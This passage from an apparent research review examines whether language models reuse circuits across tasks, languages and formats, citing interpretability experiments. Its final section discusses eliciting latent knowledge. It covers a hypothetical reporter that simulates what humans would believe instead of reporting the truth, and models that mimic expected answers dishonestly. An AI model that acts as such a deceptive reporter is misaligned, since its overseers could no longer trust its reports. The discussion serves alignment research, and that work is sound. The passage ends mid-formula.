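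Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the heads could do the same job in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly, although it always named one of the three colours. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

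The rise in accuracy is weak evidence of reuse, because the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads to the wrong ones. The negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by lowering the scores of the wrong colours. The mover heads' response is more informative, because the researchers had not changed those heads directly. The mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as their role in IOI predicts.

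The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works on both kinds of prompt. But in Colored Objects, the inhibition heads slightly hurt the unmodified model's performance. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the content gatherers identify the object too late for the inhibition heads to use it, because both are in almost the same layers. If so, layer order prevents the model from reusing a circuit it already has, much as it prevents a transformer from using one lookup twice.

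Lan and Barez (2023) found a similar pattern in GPT-2, which uses the same sub-circuit to continue sequences of digits, number words and months. This sub-circuit detects the members of a sequence and predicts the next one.

Two tasks can also share only their last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected heads using symbolic problems and found that they also had an effect on problems in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might weigh the evidence in both cases or just help produce the answer. Comparing IOI and Colored Objects has the same limitation, because both tasks end with copying a word from the prompt.

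### Overlap between unrelated tasks

If shared parts indicate a shared algorithm, unrelated tasks should have few parts in common. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about a colour in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with about 2 to 4 billion parameters each.

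For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. The researchers ran this analysis once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They estimated the effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

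With EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. If the circuits are equal in size, about 72% of each is also in the other. Two random selections of a tenth of the components would have an index of about 0.05. Li and Subramani also switched off each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

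The circuits overlap mainly because they consist largely of MLP blocks, which make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the average EAP-IG circuit in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with a tenth of the model's components has 23. Two circuits of that size containing only MLP blocks would have to share at least 20 of them, giving a Jaccard index of at least 20/26, or 0.77, however different the tasks were.

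In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words in every task. The shared components may do general work that any task needs, or different tasks may use different neurons inside them.

Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, this hurt performance on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

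Neuron circuits for different tasks, by contrast, hardly overlapped, except for the two sets of science questions. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit did, although removing the IOI neurons had no effect on IOI. But neuron circuits also varied between examples of the same task. Typically, only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the others, compared with 88.6% of the components.

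Addition problems written in digits and in words may share few neurons because many neurons respond only to certain numbers, such as results within a particular range. Different sums would then use different neurons even if the model had only one addition circuit. A small overlap between digit and word problems is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two sets of digit problems overlap.

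The scoring method affected circuit overlap more than the task did. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks. A single overlap figure is therefore weak evidence about reuse. It needs to be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks and between repeated searches on one task, using the same method and the same kind of part.

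These findings weaken the argument from the 78% overlap but don't overturn it. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so MLP blocks that every task needs can't explain their result. They also described what the heads did in each task and predicted the effect of changing them, whereas Li and Subramani's overlap figures don't depend on what the shared parts do.

### Parts that do several jobs

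The boundaries of a component need not match those of a computation, so smaller units don't fully solve the problem. *Beyond Components* splits heads and MLP blocks into perpendicular directions and finds independent computations superposed within a single component. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives weak evidence of the reverse, that computations are spread across heads. It breaks a model's attention weights into simpler pieces, and most of the pieces that determine where the model attends have some weight in every head of their layer.

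*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines transformers that learned to predict sequences produced by several independent hidden processes. The correct computation for this task is known. The models represented each process in its own set of directions, perpendicular to the others, and had to update each representation separately. The same attention heads could still take part in several updates. Other heads specialised in one process or worked together on it, depending on the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

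The task constrains only the heads' total contribution, so the heads can divide it in many ways. Comparing activations would suggest that the model keeps the two processes separate, and comparing heads would suggest that it merges them, but neither comparison would show whether a single learned computation serves both.

### Running one task with another task's circuit

Some researchers test whether one task's circuit can perform another task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that circuits for tasks that test knowledge of language itself, such as grammar, overlapped little and shared mostly MLP blocks. But these circuits performed one another's tasks better than circuits for other abilities did.

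Kisako and colleagues used such tests to separate the effect of the input from that of the computation. They asked models either to calculate an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 or to write it out in words. Both tasks start from the same expression, but their circuits were not especially similar. They also asked models which part of an expression comes first in the calculation, and which word heads the innermost phrase in a sentence. Both questions are about nested structure, but neither circuit could do the other's task.

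Successful transfer can also be misleading if a circuit includes connections that its own task doesn't need. Kisako and colleagues suspect this happened in one model when they gave every circuit the same number of connections. The circuit for writing out expressions could also calculate fairly well, but this transfer weakened when they instead used the smallest circuit that reproduced each task.

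*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows how a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. One task was addition. In the other, the model read which object was in which box and had to name the contents of one box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, worse than the corrupted baseline. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition.

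Rai and colleagues then searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of both tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but these scores don't establish reuse, because most of its connections came from only one of the original circuits. The addition circuit alone supplied 15%, the box circuit alone supplied 55%, and 28% came from both. Neither original circuit could do the other's task, so the shared 28% was not enough to make them interchangeable.

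### Several circuits for one task

Finding different circuits for two tasks is poor evidence of duplication if two searches on a single task also find different circuits. Three studies from 2026 find several circuits for a single task but reach different conclusions about whether those circuits are different mechanisms.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which a sequence of words appears twice and the model has to repeat the word that followed the sequence the first time. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

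The circuits for different word-frequency bands looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance by themselves. Swapping activations between bands also showed that the model represented them interchangeably. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization.

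Bayat Makou and colleagues think the circuits differ because the search method removes connections one at a time. When a signal can take either of two routes, small differences in the data determine which one the method keeps. Repeated searches within one frequency band also produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms, but they might still miss specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

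Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, even if the search selected only one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that this raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Rai and colleagues looked for different mechanisms within a task by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter of its prompts. They then tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another about as well as that variant's own circuit. The Jaccard index hardly distinguished the outcomes:

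| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs of variants | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction only | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

The 86 one-way results could mean that one circuit contains the other's mechanism and more, or that the two mechanisms partly overlap. The seven failures in both directions are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. In the box task, faithfulness depended on the object's position. One model's circuit for the first object in the list scored 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth.

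In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits for the same task that differ as much as possible. They penalised each new search for choosing connections that earlier searches had selected, and required the circuit to work with all other connections set to zero. For IOI in GPT-2, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both answered every prompt correctly, but they shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that one model can hold several distinct mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use.

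Chen and colleagues' own results give reasons to doubt that the second circuit is an independent copy. By their count, GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections, so two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, whereas these two shared 96. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. An independent copy should have kept the model working, unless the other remaining connections overwhelmed its signal.

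The few connections that the circuits share also seem to account for much of their performance. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 (0.15%) appeared in all of them. Using those 11 alone, the model answered more than 90% of the prompts correctly. Using only three of them, it answered 86.7% correctly.

Chen and colleagues reply that none of the three is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Searches that excluded all three failed on the full task but succeeded when the researchers separated the prompts by the order of the names. This is weaker evidence of a second mechanism than it seems, because the answer is always the first name in the text for one order and the second for the other. A circuit could therefore succeed by using position alone,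 without detecting that a name occurs twice.

The search may also create some of the variety. It keeps whichever connections produce the right answer, so it could assemble a route the full model doesn't normally use. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when the circuit only had to produce the right answer, but 0.34 when it had to reproduce the model's scores for all tokens.

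The evidence that one task can have different mechanisms is therefore strongest where circuits fail on each other's prompts, as in some of Rai and colleagues' pairs. Different lists of connections alone don't show that the mechanisms differ. This also applies when comparing two tasks, because a search could follow different routes through one shared computation and make it look like two copies.

### Whether overlap predicts accuracy

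Overlap can still be useful for prediction. De Varda and colleagues measured it in the 13 models that did much better on sums written in digits than in words. For each model, they compared the 1% of MLP neurons that most influenced sums in digits with the 1% that most influenced sums in words.

The average overlap (Jaccard index) for English words was 0.145, which is low in absolute terms but almost 30 times the 0.005 expected by chance. Models with more overlap were also more accurate on English sums, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian. The sample was only 13 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. General ability could account for part of the correlations, since larger models might have more overlap and better arithmetic for separate reasons.

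Comparisons within a model avoid that problem. De Varda and colleagues measured how strongly models relied on their neurons for digits when solving each sum written in words. In English, 12 of the 13 models relied on these neurons significantly more when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly. Models almost always failed when they hardly used these neurons, and they succeeded more often when they did use them, but still often failed.

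The link between overlap and accuracy helps show whether a model has one adder for both digits and words or two separate ones. A model with a second, well-trained adder for words should often get sums in words right without using the neurons for digits. Failure in such cases suggests that these models seldom have a good duplicate, but it could result from either poor access to a single adder or a poorly trained second one. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy.

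### A test that could establish reuse

Stronger evidence would come from changing a part of the model in one task and correctly predicting the effect in another. Naganna and colleagues came close to this with arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. In Llama 3 8B, they identified the MLP neurons that mattered most in all three formats. Removing these neurons greatly reduced performance in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

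They then took problems that the model solved as code or as word problems but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none.

The result shows that the formats share components in later layers for producing the answer, but they may not share an adder. The copied neurons were in layer 16 and later, and simple classifiers could read the answer from activations in layer 19 and later, so some of the copied activations may already have contained the answer. Two separate adders would also pass this test if they wrote their results in the same form.

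Swapping activations before the addition would avoid this problem. Suppose researchers find where a model represents the first number in "2 + 5" and replace the activation for 2 with the one for 4, so that the answer becomes 9. They then insert the same activation for 4 at the matching point in "two plus five". If the model answers "nine", the two notations share a code for quantities at that point. This would not show that they share an adder, because two separate adders could both use that code as input.

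To test the adder itself, researchers would have to change its weights. They could look for a small change that makes the model forget to carry, using only sums in digits to find it. The model would then answer 62 instead of 72 to "47 + 25". Before testing any sums in words, they would write down what each explanation predicts for "forty-seven plus twenty-five":

| Answer after the change | Most likely explanation |
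|---|---|
| "Sixty-two", with the same error on other sums that need a carry | Both notations use the changed computation |
| "Seventy-two" | Sums in words use a separate circuit, or a backup has taken over |
| Various wrong answers, including on sums without a carry | The change has damaged something else that sums in words need |

A specific error is better evidence than a general loss of accuracy, because damaging an MLP block that every task needs would be unlikely to remove only the carry. The model should also still be able to repeat "seventy-two", which would rule out damage to how it writes numbers. Changing random weights by the same amount would show how often such an error appears by chance.

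If removing the carry from sums in digits leaves sums in words intact, the researchers should also find a change that removes the carry from sums in words and check sums in digits. If the model has two separate adders, each should still work when the other is damaged. To check for a backup, the researchers could record which parts become more active after the first change and disable those too. If sums in words then fail, but didn't depend on those parts before the first change, the model had a backup rather than a separate adder for words.

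As a further check, researchers would repair the version that forgets to carry by retraining only the changed weights, using only sums written in digits. If both notations use those weights, accuracy on sums written in words should recover at about the same rate as accuracy on sums in digits.

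## Languages, formats and facts in trained language models

Real languages, unlike cloned ones, have many connections, such as names, numerals, loanwords and translated pages, so a model trained on ordinary text could share much more between them. Models do share circuits for some grammar, common concepts and arithmetic, but they often fail to use in one language a fact they learned in another.

### One circuit for English and Chinese

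In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, on indirect object identification in English and Chinese. They counted how often each attention head made a large contribution. Heads that often mattered in English tended to matter in Chinese too, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between this task and a different task in English was 0.48, so part of the similarity probably comes from heads that many tasks use. But most of the important heads had the same role in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the other one.

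Zhang and colleagues then compared GPT-2, which was trained on English, with a Chinese model of the same architecture. The two models had learned nearly the same circuit, although they share no weights. If two separate networks can learn the same algorithm, one network could presumably learn it twice, so finding the same steps in both languages is weak evidence of reuse. BLOOM uses the same heads for those steps in both languages, which is stronger evidence, although a head could still hold separate weights for each language.

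Detecting a repeated token and copying another one also work the same way whatever the tokens mean, so a shared circuit needs almost none of the translation machinery that can make sharing inefficient.

In a second task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where the verb changes to "walked" in English but stays the same in Chinese. In Qwen2-0.5B, the same heads copied the verb in both languages, but one head that favours past-tense forms was often active only in English. Switching off the MLP blocks in the last few layers reduced how often the model's top prediction was the right verb from 58% to 18% in English, but only from about 25% to 24% in Chinese, where the low starting score left less room to fall. Still, the results suggest that a model can use one circuit for what two languages share and add separate parts for what only one of them needs.

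### Shared concepts and a shared addition table

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable replacement for the model's MLP blocks, with 30 million features, and used it to trace how the model reached an answer. They then checked the explanation by changing those features in the original model.

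The model received prompts in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". It used many of the same features for smallness, opposites and largeness in all three, and separate features tracked the language. Of 27 features that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only ten had enough influence to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

The researchers next took the features for synonyms from an English prompt and substituted them for the features for opposites in English, French and Chinese prompts. As predicted, the model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. This is stronger evidence of sharing than overlap between features. But the substituted features had to be six times as strong as normal. The experiment also changed activations instead of weights, so it is more direct evidence that the languages share a code for the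 operation than that they share the computation.

Lindsey and colleagues also measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. However, the shared features were more strongly connected to output words in English than in other languages.

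The same model reuses part of its addition circuit in very different texts. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It was active in ordinary sums, in a table of rising costs, in astronomical records where the model had to predict the end time of a measurement, and in academic citations. For example, if a journal's first volume appeared in 1960, the model can get the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

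This is evidence against the separate set of arithmetic rules for every context that Kumar and colleagues feared. But all these examples use digits, so they don't show whether an adder for digits also handles number words. Lindsey and colleagues caution that they selected successful cases, and that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model also has a limited number of features, so it might use one feature to represent two similar computations in the original model.

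### Python and Rust

Programming languages often have different keywords for the same construct, such as "def" in Python and "fn" in Rust for defining a function. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, looked for neurons specific to such constructs in two code models of similar size, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek. A neuron qualified if it was active in every prompt that used the construct but not in prompts that only mentioned the keyword, for example in a comment.

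Wilam compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs by dividing the number of neurons common to both languages by the size of the smaller set:

| Construct | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 53% | 34% |
| Branches ("if") | 52% | 27% |
| Imports | 25% | 13% |
| Function definitions | 15% | 4% |
| Average of all seven | 39% | 20% |

The constructs with the most overlap were broadly the same across models, but the overlap was about twice as large in the DeepSeek model. The amount of overlap therefore depends on a model's architecture or training as well as on the two languages. Wilam tested the effect of removing neurons only on Python in the Qwen model, so the overlap doesn't establish that processing Rust code depends on a computation learned from Python.

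### Text and images

Models that accept images usually count words in a list more accurately than objects in a picture. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared text and image versions of five tasks, including counting and arithmetic, in three models. On average, the circuits for the two versions shared only 18% of their parts, after a correction for chance.

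The researchers then divided each circuit into three sections, which processed the data (the list or picture), the question, and the answer. The two circuits' data sections shared almost no parts, while their question sections shared 12% and their answer sections 38%. Swapping the question or answer sections between the circuits hardly affected performance, but swapping the data sections reduced it to the level of randomly selected parts.

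Nikankin and colleagues take the successful exchanges as a sign of redundancy, with different parts doing the same job. But if parts found with pictures also work on text, they are not a copy reserved for pictures. The model might have two routes that can each handle either input, or the search might have picked different parts of one larger circuit, as in the phantom specialization that Bayat Makou and colleagues described. The question is the same text in both versions, so an overlap of only 12% between the question sections suggests that the search misses some sharing. To find out whether the model has separate copies, researchers could remove the question section for text from the full model and measure performance on pictures.

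The data sections differ more clearly, and timing seems to be part of the reason the model is less accurate on pictures than on text. Activations for a picture become similar to those for the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after the model has passed on much of the information. Copying these later activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points and closed about a third of the gap with text. Some of the remaining circuit can therefore process pictures better when it receives them in a suitable form earlier.

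### Three explanations for a missing fact

In German films, Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt. A model might name him when asked in German who dubs Pitt, but not when asked in Japanese. Howe and Wingate relate several failures of this kind to compartmentalization, but we can't tell from a wrong answer alone how the model stores the fact. It may have a separate, weaker copy for Japanese, a single copy that is hard to retrieve from a Japanese question, or a single copy that training never linked to the Japanese question.

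These possibilities predict different results if researchers also edit the German fact, so that the model names another actor:

| How the model stores the fact | Question in Japanese | Effect of the German edit on Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | Correct if both copies are good | None |
| One copy, easy to reach | Correct | Same new answer |
| One copy, hard to reach | Often wrong, but better with a hint | Same new answer when the model reaches the fact |
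| One copy, no link | Wrong unless the hint supplies the link | None |

### Facts from one language's Wikipedia

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) collected 384 questions for *ECLeKTic* about topics with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, and translated each question into the other 11. A model's training data probably included little about these topics in the other languages, so a correct answer in one of them suggests that the model used what it had learned in the original language instead of a second copy of the fact.

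When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in the original language, it also answered correctly in another language 65% of the time. The figure was 67% for GPT-4o and between 17% and 40% for open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old, but even the weaker ones transferred more knowledge between languages than the cloned-language models of Gaber and colleagues, in which learning a fact in one copy of the language did not help the model recall it in the other.

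Names probably account for much of the transfer between languages. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer ranged from 23.5% between Portuguese and Japanese to 100% between German and Indonesian. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but they use the same alphabet, so a name can look the same in both. Sharing a few tokens between cloned languages has a similar benefit.

Goldman and colleagues then gave a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, progressively stronger hints:

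| Information in the prompt | Facts transferred |
|---|---|
| Question only | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% |
| Name of the original language | 70.0% |
| Original language and title of the article | 75.8% |
| Relevant passage in the original language | 96.0% |

The last result shows that the model could nearly always translate the answer when given the passage. Naming the language doesn't supply the fact, so the improvement from that hint suggests that some facts were stored but hard to reach. The title may help the model reach an existing link, or it may supply a missing one by giving a name in its original spelling. The facts that still did not transfer could have no link, or one too weak for these hints to help.

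Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues had earlier tried the editing test on models with 7 billion parameters in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024). They edited a model to give a false answer in one language and checked whether it gave the same answer in others. The edits carried over most often between languages with the same script. When BLOOM-7B gave a fact correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but edits carried over between such languages only 8.4% of the time.

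Correct answers in two languages therefore don't imply a single copy of the fact. The failed edits don't prove duplication either, because two of the three editing methods add a new association to the MLP blocks and may leave the original fact in place. If the model represents a name differently in English and Bengali, an edit tied to the English name might not affect the Bengali name, which could still lead to the original fact. So when an edit carries over to the other language, it supports reuse more strongly than a failure to carry over supports duplication.

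### Facts that models can complete but not recall

Similar failures occur within one language. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. It counted as known if the model could also answer four separate questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

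GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered without extra reasoning ("thinking") and 11–12% with it. The wording of the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. These models therefore show no sign of keeping a separate copy of a fact for each phrasing, unlike the small models that learned biographies and questions almost separately.

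Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% from the least popular. Among the stored facts, it could recall 84.6% from popular pages but only 63.3% from unpopular ones. In models designed for thinking, extra reasoning recovered 40–65% of facts that were stored but not known, compared with 5–20% of facts that were not stored. This pattern is more consistent with one hard-to-reach copy of a fact than with two copies, because reasoning usually helps only when the original passage also prompts the model to produce the fact.

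### The reversal curse

A model that learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may be unable to say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reverse question has to follow from the original fact, so exchanging A and B in "A is B" is not always a fair test. For example, "Tom is a doctor" doesn't tell anyone who "a doctor" refers to in another sentence.

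Ordinary training on the sentence about Barrington teaches a model to predict the film from the director, but not the director from the film. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) confirmed this limitation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models on many facts stated in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but stated the test facts in only one direction. Models trained to predict the next token answered almost none of the reverse questions.

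Training models to fill in hidden words worked much better. BERT, trained this way on facts about invented celebrities, answered 86.4% of the reverse questions. Gemma 3, which processes text only from left to right, reached 45.0% when each training sentence followed a copy of itself with some words hidden. But accuracy fell to zero if training never hid the name that answered the reverse question. The successful methods had therefore trained the models to predict the director from the film.

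Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store each direction of a fact separately. In the MLP blocks, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart and had no consistent linear relation. These measurements don't settle the question, because the researchers took them where the model was about to produce an answer. The two directions have different answers, so the activations could differ even if both used the same stored fact. Editing a fact in one direction and testing it in the other would be more informative. The training results give clearer evidence about the original failure, in which next-token training never builds a usable link from the film to its director.

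In leading models, the reversal curse has shrunk from a complete failure to a moderate gap. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74.0% in reverse. Thinking reduced the difference from nine percentage points to two. A popular fact probably appears in both directions in the training text, whereas Coda-Forno and colleagues deliberately left one direction out. GPT-5 could therefore be answering reverse questions correctly because it stored each direction separately.

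Models did just as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from a list of answers, so Calderon and colleagues argue that the link exists but is hard to use. But a model can pass this test with a fact stored in only one direction. If a question asks which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is one of the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and compare. A model that thinks before answering can get around a missing link in a similar way if it comes up with Oasis as a candidate.

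### Why concepts transfer more easily than facts

The size of the translators may explain these differences, as in the example of the two adders. A translator from "petit" to a common code for smallness is useful to every circuit that deals with size, and a vast number of sentences help train it. A link between the German and Japanese forms of a rare name may be useful for only a few facts, so learning it may take almost as much of the network's capacity as storing those facts again. The link also gets little training, because few sentences involve it.

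This would explain why models share common concepts and parts of addition more readily than facts about obscure people. Grammar falls between these cases, since models can reuse components for features that languages have in common but need extra ones for differences such as tense endings. The explanation is tentative because studies of concepts mostly change or compare activations, while studies of facts mostly count correct answers.

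Increasing a model's size seems to help it share concepts between languages more than it helps it access facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. But in the Qwen 2.5 series, Goldman and colleagues found that transfer of facts largely levelled off at 14 billion parameters, and making the model five times larger added only about seven percentage points. In the Gemma 3 series, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Facts that were stored but not recalled made up a growing share of the errors.

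As with two-step questions, thinking lets a model answering in Japanese write out a German name and then use the single copy of the fact that it learned from German text. Correct answers from a thinking model are therefore compatible with either a circuit that both languages share from the start or a single copy that the model can't reach directly.

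## Safety arguments that expect reuse in honesty, planning and empathy

Several arguments in AI safety depend on a network reusing something it has already learned. According to one, a model will answer questions honestly because it can reuse its knowledge of the world. According to another, people could redirect a model's planning because a single planning process serves all its goals. According to a third, a model will show concern for others because it would represent their experiences much as it represents its own. In each case, a network could reuse a circuit and still not behave as expected.

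### Honest answers from work already done

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show under a proposed plan. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A bad plan could pass this test by letting a thief take the diamond while a fake image covered the camera. To predict that video, the predictor would have to work out that someone will tamper with the camera, but the video wouldn't reveal the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting the system to report such information.

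A simple approach adds a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Developers train it on cases that people understand well enough to label. Two kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's internal representation of events. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator converts the diamond's coordinates into "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as the answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most.

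One argument for expecting the direct translator has three premises:

1. The predictor has already inferred what happens in the vault, because it needs this to predict the video.
2. The direct translator can reuse that inference, whereas the human simulator has to make a separate inference from the video.
3. Reuse takes less computation, so training with a penalty on computation favours the direct translator.

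The second premise is about reuse, which the reporter's design makes possible because the reporter shares the predictor's computation up to the last step. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to the third premise. The computation needed to simulate a person depends on how complicated the person's model of the world is, while the computation needed to translate depends on how complicated the predictor's model is. Suppose simulating a person takes a billion operations, and translating takes one operation for each variable in the predictor. Translating then takes a thousandth as many operations as simulating if the predictor has a million variables, but ten thousand times as many if it has ten trillion.

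The direct translator could regain its advantage if simulating a person well were very hard. The simulator would then need more and more computation to improve its answers, while the translator could reuse inference the predictor had already done. But this helps only if the training questions require such difficult inference and the translator gets more of them right. Neither might be able to answer a question about an encrypted message, for example. Direct translation would also have to save more computation than any other change to the reporter. Christiano and colleagues thought that a suitable set of questions might exist, and found this approach more promising than those they had considered before it. Developers would have to add the penalty on computation themselves, because a standard transformer runs all its layers on every token.

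A penalty on complexity has a similar weakness. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but those definitions can become very long. If the predictor describes the world as solid objects, the number of people in a room is easy to define. The definition is longer if the predictor uses molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. As with the two adders, sharing is the smaller design only while the translators are small.

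Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. A direct translator could answer as soon as the predictor had computed that the diamond was gone, whereas a human simulator would need the finished video. But sometimes the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute what is true. For example, a robber might first rig the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers at that point will answer that the diamond is safe.

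### When the model can also reuse its knowledge of people

A predictor that has learned about a world with people in it has probably learned to predict people too. According to *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, the model can reuse that machinery to give the answers people expect, but may need new machinery to put its own conclusions into words. If so, reuse favours dishonestly giving the expected answers over reporting what the model has concluded.

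Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, compares the complexity of the two options in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Both need the same world model *W*, which includes a model of people, *H*. The mimicking option adds a function *f*₋, which treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what a person would reply. The honest option adds *f*₊, which has to interpret the question's meaning. On its own, *f*₊ is more complex because it needs knowledge of language. But a world model that includes people should already contain much of that knowledge, and *f*₊ might be able to reuse it.

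Hubinger thinks this could well remove the honest option's disadvantage, which would leave the two options tied. But if *H* describes people neuron by neuron, *f*₊ can't easily extract the rules of language from it. If *H* describes how people reason in words, it will include their mistakes. The simplest way to reuse *H* would copy those mistakes, and *f*₊ would then behave like *f*₋.

A proposal by Christiano tries to give honesty an advantage. The model gets both functions, and training accepts only settings in which they agree on the training questions. If the rest of the model is chosen first and *H* last, the requirement to agree already determines part of *H*. Writing *c* for complexity in bits, the totals are roughly

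honest: *c*(*W* without *H*) + *c*(*f*₋) + *c*(*f*₊) + *c*(*H*) − *s*

mimicking: *c*(*W* without *H*) + *c*(*f*₋) + *c*(*H*).

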